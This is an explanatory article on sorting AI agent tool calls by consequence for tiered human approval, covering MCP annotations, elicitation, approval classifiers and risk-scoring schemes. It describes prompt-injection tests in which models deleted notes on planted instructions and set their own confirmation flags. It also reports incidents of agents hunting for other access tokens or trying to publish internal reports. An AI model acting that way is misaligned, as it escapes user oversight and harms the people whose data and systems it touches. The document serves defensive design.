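# Classifying AI agent tool calls by consequence for tiered approval

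## How a tool call reaches an approval decision

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on files, services or other systems. It can send an email, for example, while a chatbot without tools can only draft one. A tool call is the agent's request to run a named tool with particular arguments. Tiered approval determines which calls may run automatically and which must wait for permission. A designer sorts the calls into consequence classes, typically read, write, communicate, transact and destroy, and assigns each class to a tier, or level of required approval. Reading a folder might need no approval, while a bank transfer might need a person to check the amount and approve it.

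How well tiered approval works depends on where in the software the decision is made and on who or what makes it. Following a single request from start to finish shows both.

### One request through an office assistant

An imaginary office assistant has five tools, one for each class. `list_files` returns the names of the files in a folder, `edit_file` changes a document, `send_email` sends a message, `pay_invoice` transfers money to a supplier, and `delete_database` removes a database and its contents. A user asks the assistant to pay the March invoice from a supplier, Halden Print, and to email the supplier that it has been paid.

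According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". It produces a structured request, and ordinary program code carries the request out. OpenAI documents the same sequence for its models. Two programs are involved, the host and the server. The host is the application that runs the model, such as a coding assistant or a chat application. It forwards the model's tool calls to the server and can prompt the user for approval first. The server offers the tools and carries out the calls. Both terms come from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common open standard for connecting agents to tools.

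The host first fetches a list of tools from the server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that each entry holds a name, a description, a schema for the arguments and, optionally, annotations in which the tool's author describes its effects. The host passes this list to the model along with the user's message. The model does not receive the code behind a tool, so it infers what `delete_database` does from what the author wrote about it.

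The model begins by calling `list_files` on the invoices folder. The host forwards the call, the server reads the folder, and the file names come back to the model as text. One of them gives an invoice number and an amount. The model now chooses `pay_invoice` and fills in the arguments, and the host wraps them in a request like this one, which omits some technical fields:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
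  "params": {
    "name": "pay_invoice",
    "arguments": {
      "supplier": "Halden Print",
      "invoice": "0317",
      "amount_eur": 840
    }
  }
}
```

No money has moved yet. The request is only data in the host's memory, and the host can forward it, hold it or discard it. If the host forwards it, the server makes the payment and returns a confirmation or an error. The model reads that result, calls `send_email`, reads the result of that call, and then answers the user. The errand took three calls, so the host had three chances to stop one.

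Some tools, however, run on the model provider's own machines. When a developer enables Anthropic's web search or code execution, for example, the call has usually finished by the time the developer's application is notified of it, which is too late for an approval step in that application to block it.

### Where someone can stop the call

The simplest check is a fixed rule in the host, such as always allowing `list_files` or never allowing `delete_database`. Real hosts apply several such rules, and the order matters. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a call passes through the developer's own scripts, then deny rules, rules that require asking the user, the general permission mode, allow rules, and finally a function the developer can use to ask a user for approval. A call approved by an allow rule normally never reaches that function. So if a developer writes a spending limit into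 the function but also puts `pay_invoice` on the allow list, the limit normally won't apply to calls to `pay_invoice`.

The host then holds the call, shows the user the tool and its arguments, and waits for a response. For the payment to Halden Print, the user would see the supplier and the 840 euros and could compare them with the invoice. The Model Context Protocol architecture makes the host responsible for consent and for the user's authorization decisions. But the protocol's rules on tools only recommend that a human be able to deny calls, so a host can implement the protocol correctly without prompting the user.

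A second model, called a classifier, can take the user's place by reading the proposed call and allowing or blocking it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. This classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removed tool outputs because they can contain planted instructions. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and may try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system brings in a person. Classifiers usually review only the calls that fixed rules don't decide. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, reports that allowlists and sandboxing (running commands in an isolated environment) cover many commands, so only a small share of actions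 need the classifier.

All three of these checks happen in the host. The server can make a final check through what MCP calls elicitation, in which a server asks the user a question through the host. If the host has forwarded the payment call, the server can return a result marked "input required" with its question instead of paying. The host shows the question, and the user can accept, decline or dismiss it. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) treats these as three separate outcomes. The server acts only after the host resends the original call with the answer attached. This return-and-retry form dates from the July 2026 revision of the standard. In the announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026), the head of product at the database company Supabase gives two uses for it, confirming the cost of a new project and confirming a query that would delete data.

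A server can look up information and include it in its question to the user. For example, it can say that the database holds 40,000 customer records, which the host may have no way of knowing. But the question travels through the host, and many hosts do not relay it. When that happens, the server has to decide what to do without the user's answer. Couchbase's *Elicitation / Confirmation for Tool Calls*, the documentation for a database vendor's server, states that if the host does not support elicitation, the tool runs without confirmation, even if the operator has listed it as requiring it.

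*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the MCP standard does not settle whether a server should proceed or refuse when it cannot ask the user for confirmation. The server also cannot see whether the host has already prompted the user. The paper describes a database server whose tool for dropping a database asks for confirmation when it can and proceeds when it cannot. Two popular hosts, Cline and LibreChat, by default neither relay such questions nor prompt before MCP calls. If the tool is called through either host with these defaults, it drops the database without asking anyone, even though both the server and the standard provide for confirmation.

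### A confirmation argument is not approval

Some tool developers try to handle approval inside the tool. For example, they give `delete_database` an extra argument, `confirm`, and make the tool refuse to run unless its value is true. The model fills in all the arguments, including `confirm`, so this check doesn't require a person's approval as a dialog box would.

Yao and colleagues tested a server whose tool for deleting notes required `confirm=true`. The user asked for one particular note to be deleted. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a low-cost model, supplied the flag on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had asked for confirmation and without consulting the user. The user did want that note deleted, but the list of notes also contained a planted instruction to delete a second note, which the user had never mentioned. In the runs where the planted text did not name the flag, the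 five models tested made 169 attempts to delete the second note, and 127 succeeded with a flag the model had set itself. The other 42 failed, so the flag stopped some deletions, but no person approved the 127 that went through. A code that the server gives the model to repeat back has the same defect, because the model can return it without asking anyone.

The key difference is who supplies the answer. With elicitation, the host supplies it in a separate field, outside the arguments the model writes. The setting `requires_confirmation` in Mistral AI's *Human-in-the-loop* documentation has a name similar to `confirm`, but the developer sets it in the tool's configuration, and the call then waits for a decision from a user or from the developer's system. Even with a separate field, a server that receives "accept" has only the host's reply and can't verify that a person gave the answer. For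 example, a sample host in Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, a guide for Python developers, automatically accepts every question with a prewritten answer, as a stand-in for a real user interface.

### Why not ask every time

If an agent prompts for every tool call, people see so many dialogs that they stop reading them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. The errand above would need three dialogs for two small requests, including one for listing a folder, and a working day would need hundreds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports an experiment in which human reviewers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

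Never asking for approval spares the user the work of reviewing tool calls, but it leaves the model's judgement as the only safeguard on a bank transfer. Some errors can be corrected later, but an email sent to the wrong customer cannot be recalled, and a deleted database cannot be restored without a backup.

Tiered approval is meant to direct the user's attention to the calls where it matters most. The way people use agents offers some support for this approach. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a summary of Anthropic's research, reports that most agent actions are low-risk and reversible, and that only a tiny fraction have irreversible consequences, such as messages to outside recipients. Most of the difficulty is in recognising those calls before they run, from the tool's name, its arguments or what its author has declared about it.

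### How a bad call arises

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and its internal incident log supplies examples.

An agent overreaches when it understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow. Anthropic calls this overeager behavior. One agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens it could use. The office assistant would overreach if it were asked to tidy the finance folder and also deleted a database that looked out of date.

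In an honest mistake, the agent is wrong about what its call will affect. For example, it confuses a shared resource with a test copy, or pays Halden Press when the user meant Halden Print. In a similar case from the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

Prompt injection is text planted in content an agent reads to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. It works because language models follow instructions wherever they find them and, according to a post on annotations by Model Context Protocol maintainers, cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from an attacker's. Even `list_files` can expose an agent to prompt injection, because whoever names a file chooses text that the model will read. In tests by Yao and colleagues, the planted instruction arrived through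 a similarly harmless listing tool. Across all versions of the test server, four of the five models carried out the unwanted deletion in 479 of their 960 runs, and the fifth never did.

The remaining cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. In its March 2026 account, Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time, though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment.

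Blocking the call works equally well against all four, but some are harder for the user to notice than others. An injected call may be fairly easy to catch, because a payment to a supplier the user has never heard of stands out in an approval prompt. An honest mistake produces a prompt almost identical to the one the user expected, with one word wrong in the supplier's name. A misaligned model could deliberately choose arguments that look ordinary. The `confirm` argument fails in every case, because a mistaken model sets it in good faith.

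### Counting the errors of a check

A check's false-negative rate is the share of dangerous tool calls that it lets through. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless calls that it blocks or sends for approval.

In this invented example, the office assistant makes 1,000 calls in a month: 700 to `list_files`, 200 to `edit_file`, 80 to `send_email`, 15 to `pay_invoice` and 5 to `delete_database`. Twenty of the calls are dangerous (4 edits, 10 emails, 4 payments and 2 deletions), and the other 980 are harmless. The table shows the results of five possible rules.

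| Tools that need approval | Prompts | Dangerous calls let through | False-negative rate | Harmless calls sent for approval | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 0 of 980 | 0% |
| `pay_invoice`, `delete_database` | 20 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 14 of 980 | 1.4% |
| The same and `send_email` | 100 | 4 of 20 | 20% | 84 of 980 | 8.6% |
| The same and `edit_file` | 300 | 0 of 20 | 0% | 280 of 980 | 28.6% |
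| All five | 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0% | 980 of 980 | 100% |

Each step down the table catches at least as many dangerous calls and interrupts the user more often. The last step adds 700 prompts without catching any more dangerous calls, but only because the example assumes that listing files is always safe. Under the rule that covers emails, payments and deletions, 84 of the 100 prompts concern harmless calls. The rule's false-positive rate is only 8.6%, but harmless calls are so much more common than dangerous ones that they still cause most of the prompts.

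The table also makes the rules look more effective than they are, because it counts a dangerous call as caught whenever the user is prompted. If the user approves half of the 16 dangerous calls that the same rule sends for approval, 12 of the 20 go ahead, including the 4 the rule missed, and the overall false-negative rate rises from 20% to 60%.

Both rates weight every error equally. A lost database counts as much as a misdirected email, and a needless prompt about a payment counts as much as one about a folder. Requiring approval only for payments and deletions looks poor at 70%, but all 14 of the calls it misses are edits and emails. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those edits and emails can do.

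## Published schemes for sorting tool calls and the approval rule for each class

Whether an unreviewed edit or email is acceptable depends on what it can do. Nobody can assess that separately for each of a thousand calls, so people assign each tool to a consequence class in advance. No standard defines the five classes read, write, communicate, transact and destroy. Most published schemes use fewer classes or divide tool calls differently, but nearly all of them can be translated into these five, with some loss.

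### Five classes and their usual rules

A read call returns information and changes nothing. A write call creates or changes something in the user's own files or accounts, and the user can normally undo it. A communicate call sends content to another person or makes it public. A transact call spends or moves money. A destroy call removes something that the user cannot readily restore.

| Class | Tool in the office assistant | Typical rule | What the user sees |
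|---|---|---|---|
| Read | `list_files` | Run freely | Nothing |
| Write | `edit_file` | Run and log | A log entry, after the fact |
| Communicate | `send_email` | Preview before sending | The recipients and the full text |
| Transact | `pay_invoice` | Confirm amount and payee | 840 euros to Halden Print |
| Destroy | `delete_database` | Refuse, or require explicit approval | The name of the database, if the host allows the call at all |

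The approval rules differ because each class of tool call can go wrong in a different way. Logging doesn't prevent errors, but it is enough when the user can use the log to restore what was changed. Nobody can recall a sent email, so the user has to read it before it is sent. Payment errors are usually in the amount or the payee, and a short dialog can show both. A designer who sees no reason for an office assistant to drop databases can block all deletions without asking the user.

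Under these rules, the user would see two approval prompts for the Halden Print errand, one for the payment and one for the email. In the hypothetical month of 1,000 calls, the user would see 100 prompts, or 95 if the host refuses every deletion.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) divides business tools into three classes: read, write and commit. Read tools have no side effects, so an agent may call them speculatively. Write tools change things within the caller's own scope. Commit tools have effects that are irreversible or reach beyond that scope, such as sending, paying, deleting, or publishing content to every store in a chain. Commit tools always require a preview and sometimes require approval.

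*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) interrupts the user more as the risk of a call rises. Low-risk calls run and are logged. Medium-risk calls trigger a notification and give the user a brief window, perhaps 30 seconds, to cancel. High-risk calls wait until the user approves, rejects or modifies them. The cancellation window takes less attention than an approval dialog, but it protects only a user who is watching, so it suits a draft or an edit better than a bank transfer.

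Unclassified tools also need a rule. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), the host applies deny rules first, then allow rules, and asks a person to approve any remaining calls, including those to unclassified tools.

### Labels in the tool's definition

One early scheme used a single flag. In 2023 OpenAI let developers connect custom versions of ChatGPT to outside web services and mark any operation with `x-openai-isConsequential`. According to OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions*, if the flag is true, ChatGPT asks the user before every run and doesn't show an "always allow" button. If it is false, ChatGPT shows the button, so the user can approve once and stop further prompts. If the developer omits the flag, ChatGPT sets it by the type of web request. GET requests, which normally fetch data, default to false, and all others default to true. These defaults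 date from at least November 2023, when users quoted them in a forum thread titled *This warning will scare some users*.

Microsoft adopted the same flag for Microsoft 365 Copilot, with the same split between GET and other requests. Creating a reminder does little harm, but it is a POST request, so Copilot asks for approval every time. Microsoft tells developers to set the flag to false to stop the prompt. The flag cannot distinguish small effects from large ones when both are marked true. OpenAI's sample code marks updating a to-do list as consequential, and its guidance gives booking and paying for a hotel room as a good example of a consequential action. OpenAI now files this documentation under legacy APIs.

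The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had four such labels since March 2025. Each is a yes-or-no hint, and the protocol's maintainers describe something a host could do differently in response to each.

| Annotation | What true means | Default if missing | Host behaviour it enables |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool can overwrite or remove things, as well as add them | True | Show a warning before running |
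| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry safely after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside entities | True | Check the output for untrusted content and flag that the call crosses a trust boundary |

Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for C# developers, says that `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` matter mainly for tools that write. The defaults assume the worst case, so if a server declares nothing about `list_files`, a host that follows them treats it like `delete_database`. Many servers ship without annotations. Hosts should act on the hints only when they trust the server.

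An author who fills in the fields for the office assistant could reasonably arrive at these values, assuming that `edit_file` replaces a document's whole text:

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list_files` | True | Not relevant | Not relevant | False |
| `edit_file` | False | True | True | False |
| `send_email` | False | False | False | True |
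| `pay_invoice` | False | False | False | True |
| `delete_database` | False | True | True | False |

The five classes reduce to three patterns. An email and a payment share one because both add something to the outside world and no field records whether money is spent. Editing a document and deleting a database share another. A host that shows a warning only when `destructiveHint` is true would therefore warn about every edit but not about payments. The definition contrasts destructive updates with additive ones, and a payment is additive because it adds a transaction, though a tool's author might mark `pay_invoice` as destructive because it lowers the bank balance. An additive call can still be irreversible, as a sent email is, while version history can undo a destructive edit.

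By early 2026 the community had filed five proposals for new annotations or related features, including a draft on trust and data sensitivity from GitHub and OpenAI. The maintainers first ask what a host would do differently because of a proposal, which is also a good test for classes in general. Payments clearly pass, since a host would ask the user to confirm an amount and a payee, whereas for a message it would show a preview.

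### Sorting by function and by access

In August 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two taxonomies of agent tools, after a workshop with about 140 experts. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* lists seven ways participants thought tools could be sorted: by function, access, risk, reliability, modality (such as text or robot commands), ease of monitoring, and the agent's autonomy in using them. The participants did not settle on one, and some preferred to combine several.

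The taxonomy by function sorts tools into three groups. Perception tools let a model observe its environment, for instance by searching the internet or an internal database. Reasoning tools help it plan, calculate or manage its memory. Action tools affect the environment directly, and NIST divides them into authentication, computer use, running code, software extensions, physical extensions, human interaction and agent interaction.

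This taxonomy is too coarse for approval. `list_files` is a perception tool, and the assistant's other four tools are all action tools. The subtypes don't help much because they sort tools by technical channel. A calendar and a social media service are both software extensions, although one call may add a private appointment and the other may publish a post to strangers. NIST intended the taxonomy as a shared vocabulary for developers to describe what their agents can do and for users to report flaws. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, applied it to 177,436 public MCP tools. File editing and drone steering were both classed as action, and Stein rated the stakes separately, using US survey data on how much the decisions in an occupation affect other people.

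NIST's other taxonomy crosses write permission with trust in the environment, and fills the grid with kinds of agent:

| | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted environment | Answering from a document store | Using one application's interface | Coding agent in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted environment | Deep research | Browser use | Computer use |

The columns limit how much damage a bad call can do, and the rows affect how likely one is, since an agent in an untrusted environment is more likely to encounter planted instructions. An approval scheme can use both, but the grid classifies whole systems rather than individual calls, so every call the office assistant makes would fall in the same cell. The assistant belongs in the constrained write column because its tools go through fixed interfaces. It belongs in the trusted row only as long as outsiders can't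 choose the text it reads, and a supplier can already do that by naming an invoice file.

### Risk levels

Other schemes skip the kind of effect and rate the risk directly. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, did this for 6,108 tools from two research collections. They were studying retrieval, the step that selects which tools from a large library an agent gets to see, and they wanted it to offer fewer dangerous ones. Their rubric has five levels:

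| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| L1 Safe | Read-only, with no side effects or sensitive access |
| L2 Low | Minor reversible actions, or access to non-sensitive personal data |
| L3 Medium | Access to sensitive data, or persistent writes |
| L4 High | Actions that nobody can undo, or power over security controls or the system as a whole |
| L5 Critical | Harm on a large scale, breaking into systems, or a grave loss of privacy |

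The criteria for L3 are joined by "or", so a tool that reads medical records and a tool that saves a document can both be L3, though a user would need to check different things before approving each. `edit_file` could be L2 as a minor reversible action or L3 as a persistent write.

Three language models labelled each tool from its name and description, and the authors reviewed cases where the votes differed by two levels or more. A human researcher then labelled 150 of the tools independently. The researcher's labels matched the original ones for 60% of these tools and were within one level for 77.3%. Most of the larger disagreements involved vague descriptions of access to personal, financial or health data, where the researcher chose the higher level. This agreement is weak for labels that might be used to decide which calls need approval. Overall, 94% of the tools were labelled L1 or L2,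 and only six were labelled L5. A rule requiring approval from L3 upwards would cover 347 tools.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) recommends rating each tool's risk as low, medium or high. Suggested factors are whether the tool reads or writes, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs, and its financial impact. A high rating can make the system pause for automated checks or pass the decision to a person. The guide has no formula for combining the factors, so two careful developers could rate the same tool differently.

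It also recommends human oversight of sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions until the developer has more confidence in the agent. Its examples are cancelling orders, making payments and authorizing large refunds. A rating assigned to the tool as a whole can't distinguish large refunds from small ones, because the amount is in the call's arguments. The host needs an additional rule that checks the amount.

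OpenAI now lets ChatGPT users partly decide which actions need approval. *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings for connected apps: always ask, allow read actions, allow low-risk actions, and allow all actions, though not every account gets all four. ChatGPT may ask before taking a higher-risk action or refuse to take it, and an action may need extra review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. The examples range from creating a file to making a purchase, so it is hard for users to predict which actions count as low-risk.

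### Five questions in one label

These schemes classify calls differently partly because they use different criteria. The criteria are what kind of effect the call has, whether anyone can undo it, whether it reaches beyond the user, whether it touches sensitive data, and whether it involves money. A call can score high on one of these and low on all the others.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gives each tool one or more action types, such as read, delete, send or spend. Separate labels show any sensitive data the tool handles and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world. The data label is useful for a call that reads a bank record, which the five-class scheme would let run without approval because it is an ordinary read, even though the information is sensitive.

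| Scheme | Kind of effect | Reversibility | Reach | Data sensitivity | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP annotations | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| NIST, by function | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| NIST, by access | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's ratings | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Yan | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The five classes also mix the axes. Read and write are kinds of effect, communicate is mostly about reach, transact is about money, and destroy is about reversibility. This makes the classes easy to explain, but a single call can belong to several of them. For example, paying a non-refundable deposit spends money, reaches another party, and can't be undone.

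### Why the classes have no single order

The rules in the table of five classes get stricter towards the bottom, but a call in a lower class isn't always more serious. Transact comes after communicate, for example, yet a five-euro purchase is hardly worse than an email to every customer.

Published rankings conflict on how to weigh deleting a file against reaching an outside party. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades the harm that agents do under attack by checking, in order, whether the action gave someone new access or powers, whether it reached another party, and whether it was irreversible. Permanently deleting the user's own file is level 3 on its scale from 0 to 6, while a malicious email to an outsider is level 4, whatever it contains. Li and colleagues put file deletion at L4, one step below the top of their scale, and their rubric has no level specifically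 for reaching an outside party.

If one call is at least as serious as another on every axis, it ranks at least as high. This rule gives only a partial order, in which some pairs of calls have no ranking. For example, an email to an outsider is worse on reach, but a deletion without a backup may be worse on permanence, so ranking them requires weighing reach against permanence. Organizations can reasonably disagree about this. A law firm might fear the misdirected email more, while a laboratory with ten years of measurements in one database might fear the deletion more.

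### Taking the highest tier

A designer can avoid most of these comparisons by setting a tier on each axis separately and applying the strictest. Yan's software does this with rules that allow a call, ask the user or deny it. If "read" is set to allow and "financial data" to ask, reading a bank record prompts the user. The designer still has to decide where asking begins on each axis, but doesn't have to value a privacy breach in euros. A low score on one axis also can't cancel a high score on another, so a deletion that costs nothing still needs approval. The "or" in the L1 to L5 rubric has much the same effect, except that the label doesn't show which criterion applied.

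The combined rule produces more prompts. If each of five axes independently flags 5% of harmless calls, the rule flags 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%, of them. Real flags overlap, which lowers the figure, but adding an axis never does. One wrong or missing label is enough to cause a needless prompt, and MCP's cautious defaults can flag an unlabeled tool on several axes at once.

Giving each call the highest tier it reaches on any axis also discards information. A five-euro purchase and the loss of a customer database may both be classed as "ask", so the approval dialog has to make the difference clear. And a call that is moderately worrying on four axes gets the same tier as a call that is moderately worrying on one.

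### The flaw in adding scores

Adding the scores up would let several moderate concerns count for more than one. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, show how this goes wrong. They write about banks, which need to know how thoroughly to test an agent before using it, and they give each tool available to the agent a weight:

| Type of tool | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 |
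| Reads from an external service | 1 |
| Writes, reversibly | 2.5 |
| Writes, irreversibly (such as a wire transfer) | 5 |

Simply adding the scores gives forty internal read endpoints a total of 40 × 0.5 = 20, while one wire transfer tool scores 5. An agent that can only look things up would therefore seem four times as risky as one that can send money abroad. Splitting one read tool into several would also raise an agent's score without changing what it can do.

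Their alternative caps the tool score and blends it with two other ratings:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × min(T, 20)

T is the sum of the weights. I is the worst harm an error could cause, rated from 1 to 10. A is the agent's autonomy, rated from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). The highest possible R is 38. Agents scoring 28.5 or above go into the strictest tier, and those scoring below 15.2 go into the lightest.

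The paper's test case is a document indexer with 60 internal read tools, an impact (I) of 2 and an autonomy (A) of 1. Adding I × A and the tool weights gives 2 + 30 = 32. The bounded formula gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2, which puts the indexer in the lightest tier. The tool term contributes at most 8 points, so tool count alone cannot move an agent out of that tier.

The cap alone does not correct the ranking, because forty read endpoints still contribute 8 points and a single wire transfer tool only 2. The I × A term separates them. A fully autonomous payment agent with an impact of 10 scores 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 5 = 32, far above the indexer. The weights, the cap and the 0.6 were chosen for a simulation, and according to the paper, a real institution would have to calibrate the cap against its own data.

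The formula would be a poor guide to approving individual calls, because A already reflects how much approval there is. If the payment agent has an impact of 9 and a person approves every action, its score falls to 7.4, below the indexer's. Dropping the approvals because of that low score would remove the reason for it. A single call also uses only one tool, so the number of other tools the agent has shouldn't affect that call's class. Taking the highest tier avoids the counting problem, because forty harmless reads would still be classed as reads.

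## Reads with side effects and writes whose impact depends on the environment

Most of these schemes assign each tool a single class for all its calls. This doesn't work for reads that have effects a user would want to know about, or for writes that are trivial in one environment and disastrous in another. Programmers met both problems long before AI agents, when they tried to separate operations that read data from operations that change it.

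### Commands and queries

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, divided a program's operations into commands, which change something and return no result, and queries, which return a result and change nothing. Fowler (2005), in *Command Query Separation*, explains that a programmer can insert queries anywhere and reorder them with confidence, but has to be more careful with commands. An approval scheme that lets reads run freely likewise relies on them changing nothing.

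An operation's name is a poor guide to whether it reads or writes. *Output arguments*, a page on the Eiffel website, points out that `read_character` is a command, an operation that changes state, because it moves the file's cursor forward. Some operations both read and write. Fowler's example is "pop", which returns the top item of a list and removes it. He likes the principle of keeping reads and writes separate but is willing to break it to keep pop.

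Fowler also explains why a programming language can't easily detect which operations change something. The rule covers only observable state. An operation that caches its result to return it faster next time changes the computer's memory, but the caller sees no difference. Someone has to decide which changes count, so Fowler finds it more reasonable for programmers to mark the operations. MCP's `readOnlyHint` annotation is one such mark.

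### Safe and idempotent requests on the web

Every request in HTTP, the protocol behind the web, carries a similar mark called a method, such as GET to fetch something, POST to submit data, PUT to replace something or DELETE to remove it. Under RFC 9110, the current standard, a method is safe if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the client (the program making the request) neither requests nor expects a change on the server. Of these four methods, only GET is safe.

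An HTTP method is idempotent if repeating a request has the same intended effect as making it once. PUT, DELETE and all the safe methods are idempotent. A program can use this property to decide whether to retry a request after a lost connection, but an idempotent request can still be harmful, because deleting a database once is enough to destroy it.

A safe request can still have side effects, because the definition of "safe" depends on what the client asked for. RFC 9110 gives two examples. Most servers log every request, and the log could eventually fill the disk and make the server fail. Following an advertising link often charges the advertiser. Both requests still count as safe because the client didn't ask for these effects and isn't accountable for them. This definition divides responsibility between two programs reasonably, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to approve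 a call, since the money is spent either way.

The HTTP method can also make a request look riskier than it is. Some searches are too long for a web address, so many services accept them by POST, which doesn't identify them to other software as read-only. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a new safe method for such searches. OpenAI's 2023 default for custom ChatGPT actions exempted only GET, so it would have prompted the user to approve a search sent by POST or QUERY.

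### The Google Web Accelerator

In 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, which sped up browsing by fetching the links on a page before the user clicked them. Safe methods such as GET exist partly to allow this kind of prefetching. But many web applications had made "delete this" an ordinary link, which sends a GET request. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, warned that prefetching inside a password-protected application could have the same effect as clicking every such link on the page. Developers had often added a JavaScript confirmation dialog, but Web Accelerator didn't run JavaScript, so the dialog never appeared.

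Developers disagreed about who was at fault. In *Google Web Accelerator == Pitiless Enforcer of Web Design Patterns*, Lefkowitz defended Google for following the rules and concluded that ten years of web applications needed urgent review. Bicking thought Google should have designed for the web as it was, and pointed out that Mozilla rarely prefetched links unless the page's author had opted in. Bicking also thought it unrealistic to review every old application, because many had no maintainer. A later version of Web Accelerator seemed to skip links containing a question mark, which often carry instructions to the server.

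Willison at first sided with the application developers, because the standard of the time said only that GET "SHOULD NOT" take actions, which allows exceptions, and a login seemed protection enough. He then changed his mind because a malicious page could trigger the same links in a logged-in user's browser even without Web Accelerator. RFC 9110 is stricter and says that if a link performs an unsafe action, the site's owner must disable that action for safe methods such as GET.

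A host that automatically approves every tool marked `readOnlyHint: true` runs the same risk as Web Accelerator did, because it relies on a label that someone else may have got wrong. MCP reduces this risk by treating unlabelled tools as destructive, whereas web links were treated as safe by default, so carelessness in MCP usually causes an unnecessary prompt. But a tool that its author has explicitly mislabelled as read-only is as dangerous as a wrongly used link was in 2005.

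### Five ways a read can matter

Even a correctly labelled read can do something that the user would have wanted to review.

A read can cost money. If a company pays 2 euros for each credit report, an agent that looks up 500 customers spends 1,000 euros. The tool changes no records, so calling it "read-only" is arguably still correct, just as a GET request still counts as safe when it triggers an advertising charge.

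A read can change a small piece of state. For example, many mail programs mark a message as read when something opens it. If an assistant opens a customer's complaint, a user who relies on the unread mark to decide what to answer could miss it. A tool that causes this change is not read-only, although its author might consider the change too small to count. Following Meyer's principle of command-query separation, the author could provide one tool to fetch the message and another to mark it as read.

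A read can also send data out inside the query. To fetch a web page, the agent sends an address to the server that hosts it, and an injected instruction can make the agent include the text of a contract in that address. The server's owner can then read the contract in the server's logs. The call changes nothing on either side, so the "read-only" label is correct, but it discloses data just as `send_email` can. To prevent this, Model Context Protocol recommends that hosts show the user a tool's inputs before the call. A host that skips this step for read-only tools loses that protection.

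Reading private records can expose them later, even though the read itself changes nothing. Once an agent opens a payroll file, the salaries are in the model's context, and the agent may include them in a later email. The draft MCP annotations from GitHub and OpenAI would let a server mark individual results as sensitive or private.

A read can also bring untrusted text into the session, such as a web page with planted instructions. `openWorldHint` is meant to warn of this. According to Model Context Protocol, "external" may mean outside the company network or beyond the local machine, depending on where the server runs. The office assistant's `list_files` counts as closed-world under either definition, even though a supplier may have chosen the file names. The damage this text can do depends on the agent's other tools.

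| What the read does | Is "read-only" correct? | Does another MCP annotation warn the host? |
|---|---|---|
| Costs money | Arguably | No |
| Marks a message as read | No | No |
| Sends data out in the query | Yes | Partly, `openWorldHint` |
| Exposes private records | Yes | No |
| Brings in untrusted text | Yes | Partly, `openWorldHint` |

The label is accurate in the last three rows, but that doesn't mean the calls need no review. Asking the user to approve every read would bring back the flood of dialogs, so a designer may do better with limits that apply without a prompt, such as a monthly budget for paid lookups or a list of websites the agent may contact. The MCP maintainers likewise leave the prevention of data theft to network controls and sandboxing, because an annotation can't enforce anything.

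### The same write in different environments

Programmers use git, a version control program, to record successive versions of their files. The command `git reset --hard` returns the files to the last recorded version. The same command loses nothing if the programmer has recorded every change, but wipes out an afternoon's work if the programmer hasn't recorded it yet.

| Call | Mild case | Serious case | What decides |
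|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all rows from `customers` | A test copy | The production database, which the business runs on | Where the connection leads |
| `git push`, which uploads recorded versions | The team's private repository | A public repository | The repository's visibility |
| `git reset --hard` | All work recorded | Unrecorded changes | The files on disk |

On the 0 to 10 scale that Anthropic uses to grade harm in Claude Code sessions, overwriting a scratch file is a 0 and deleting rows from a production database is a 7. The classifier in Claude Code now receives the repository's git status before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and it checks whether a push is going to a public, private or trusted destination. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to complete a routine upload of a report to an internal drive and tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing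 site instead, which would have leaked it.

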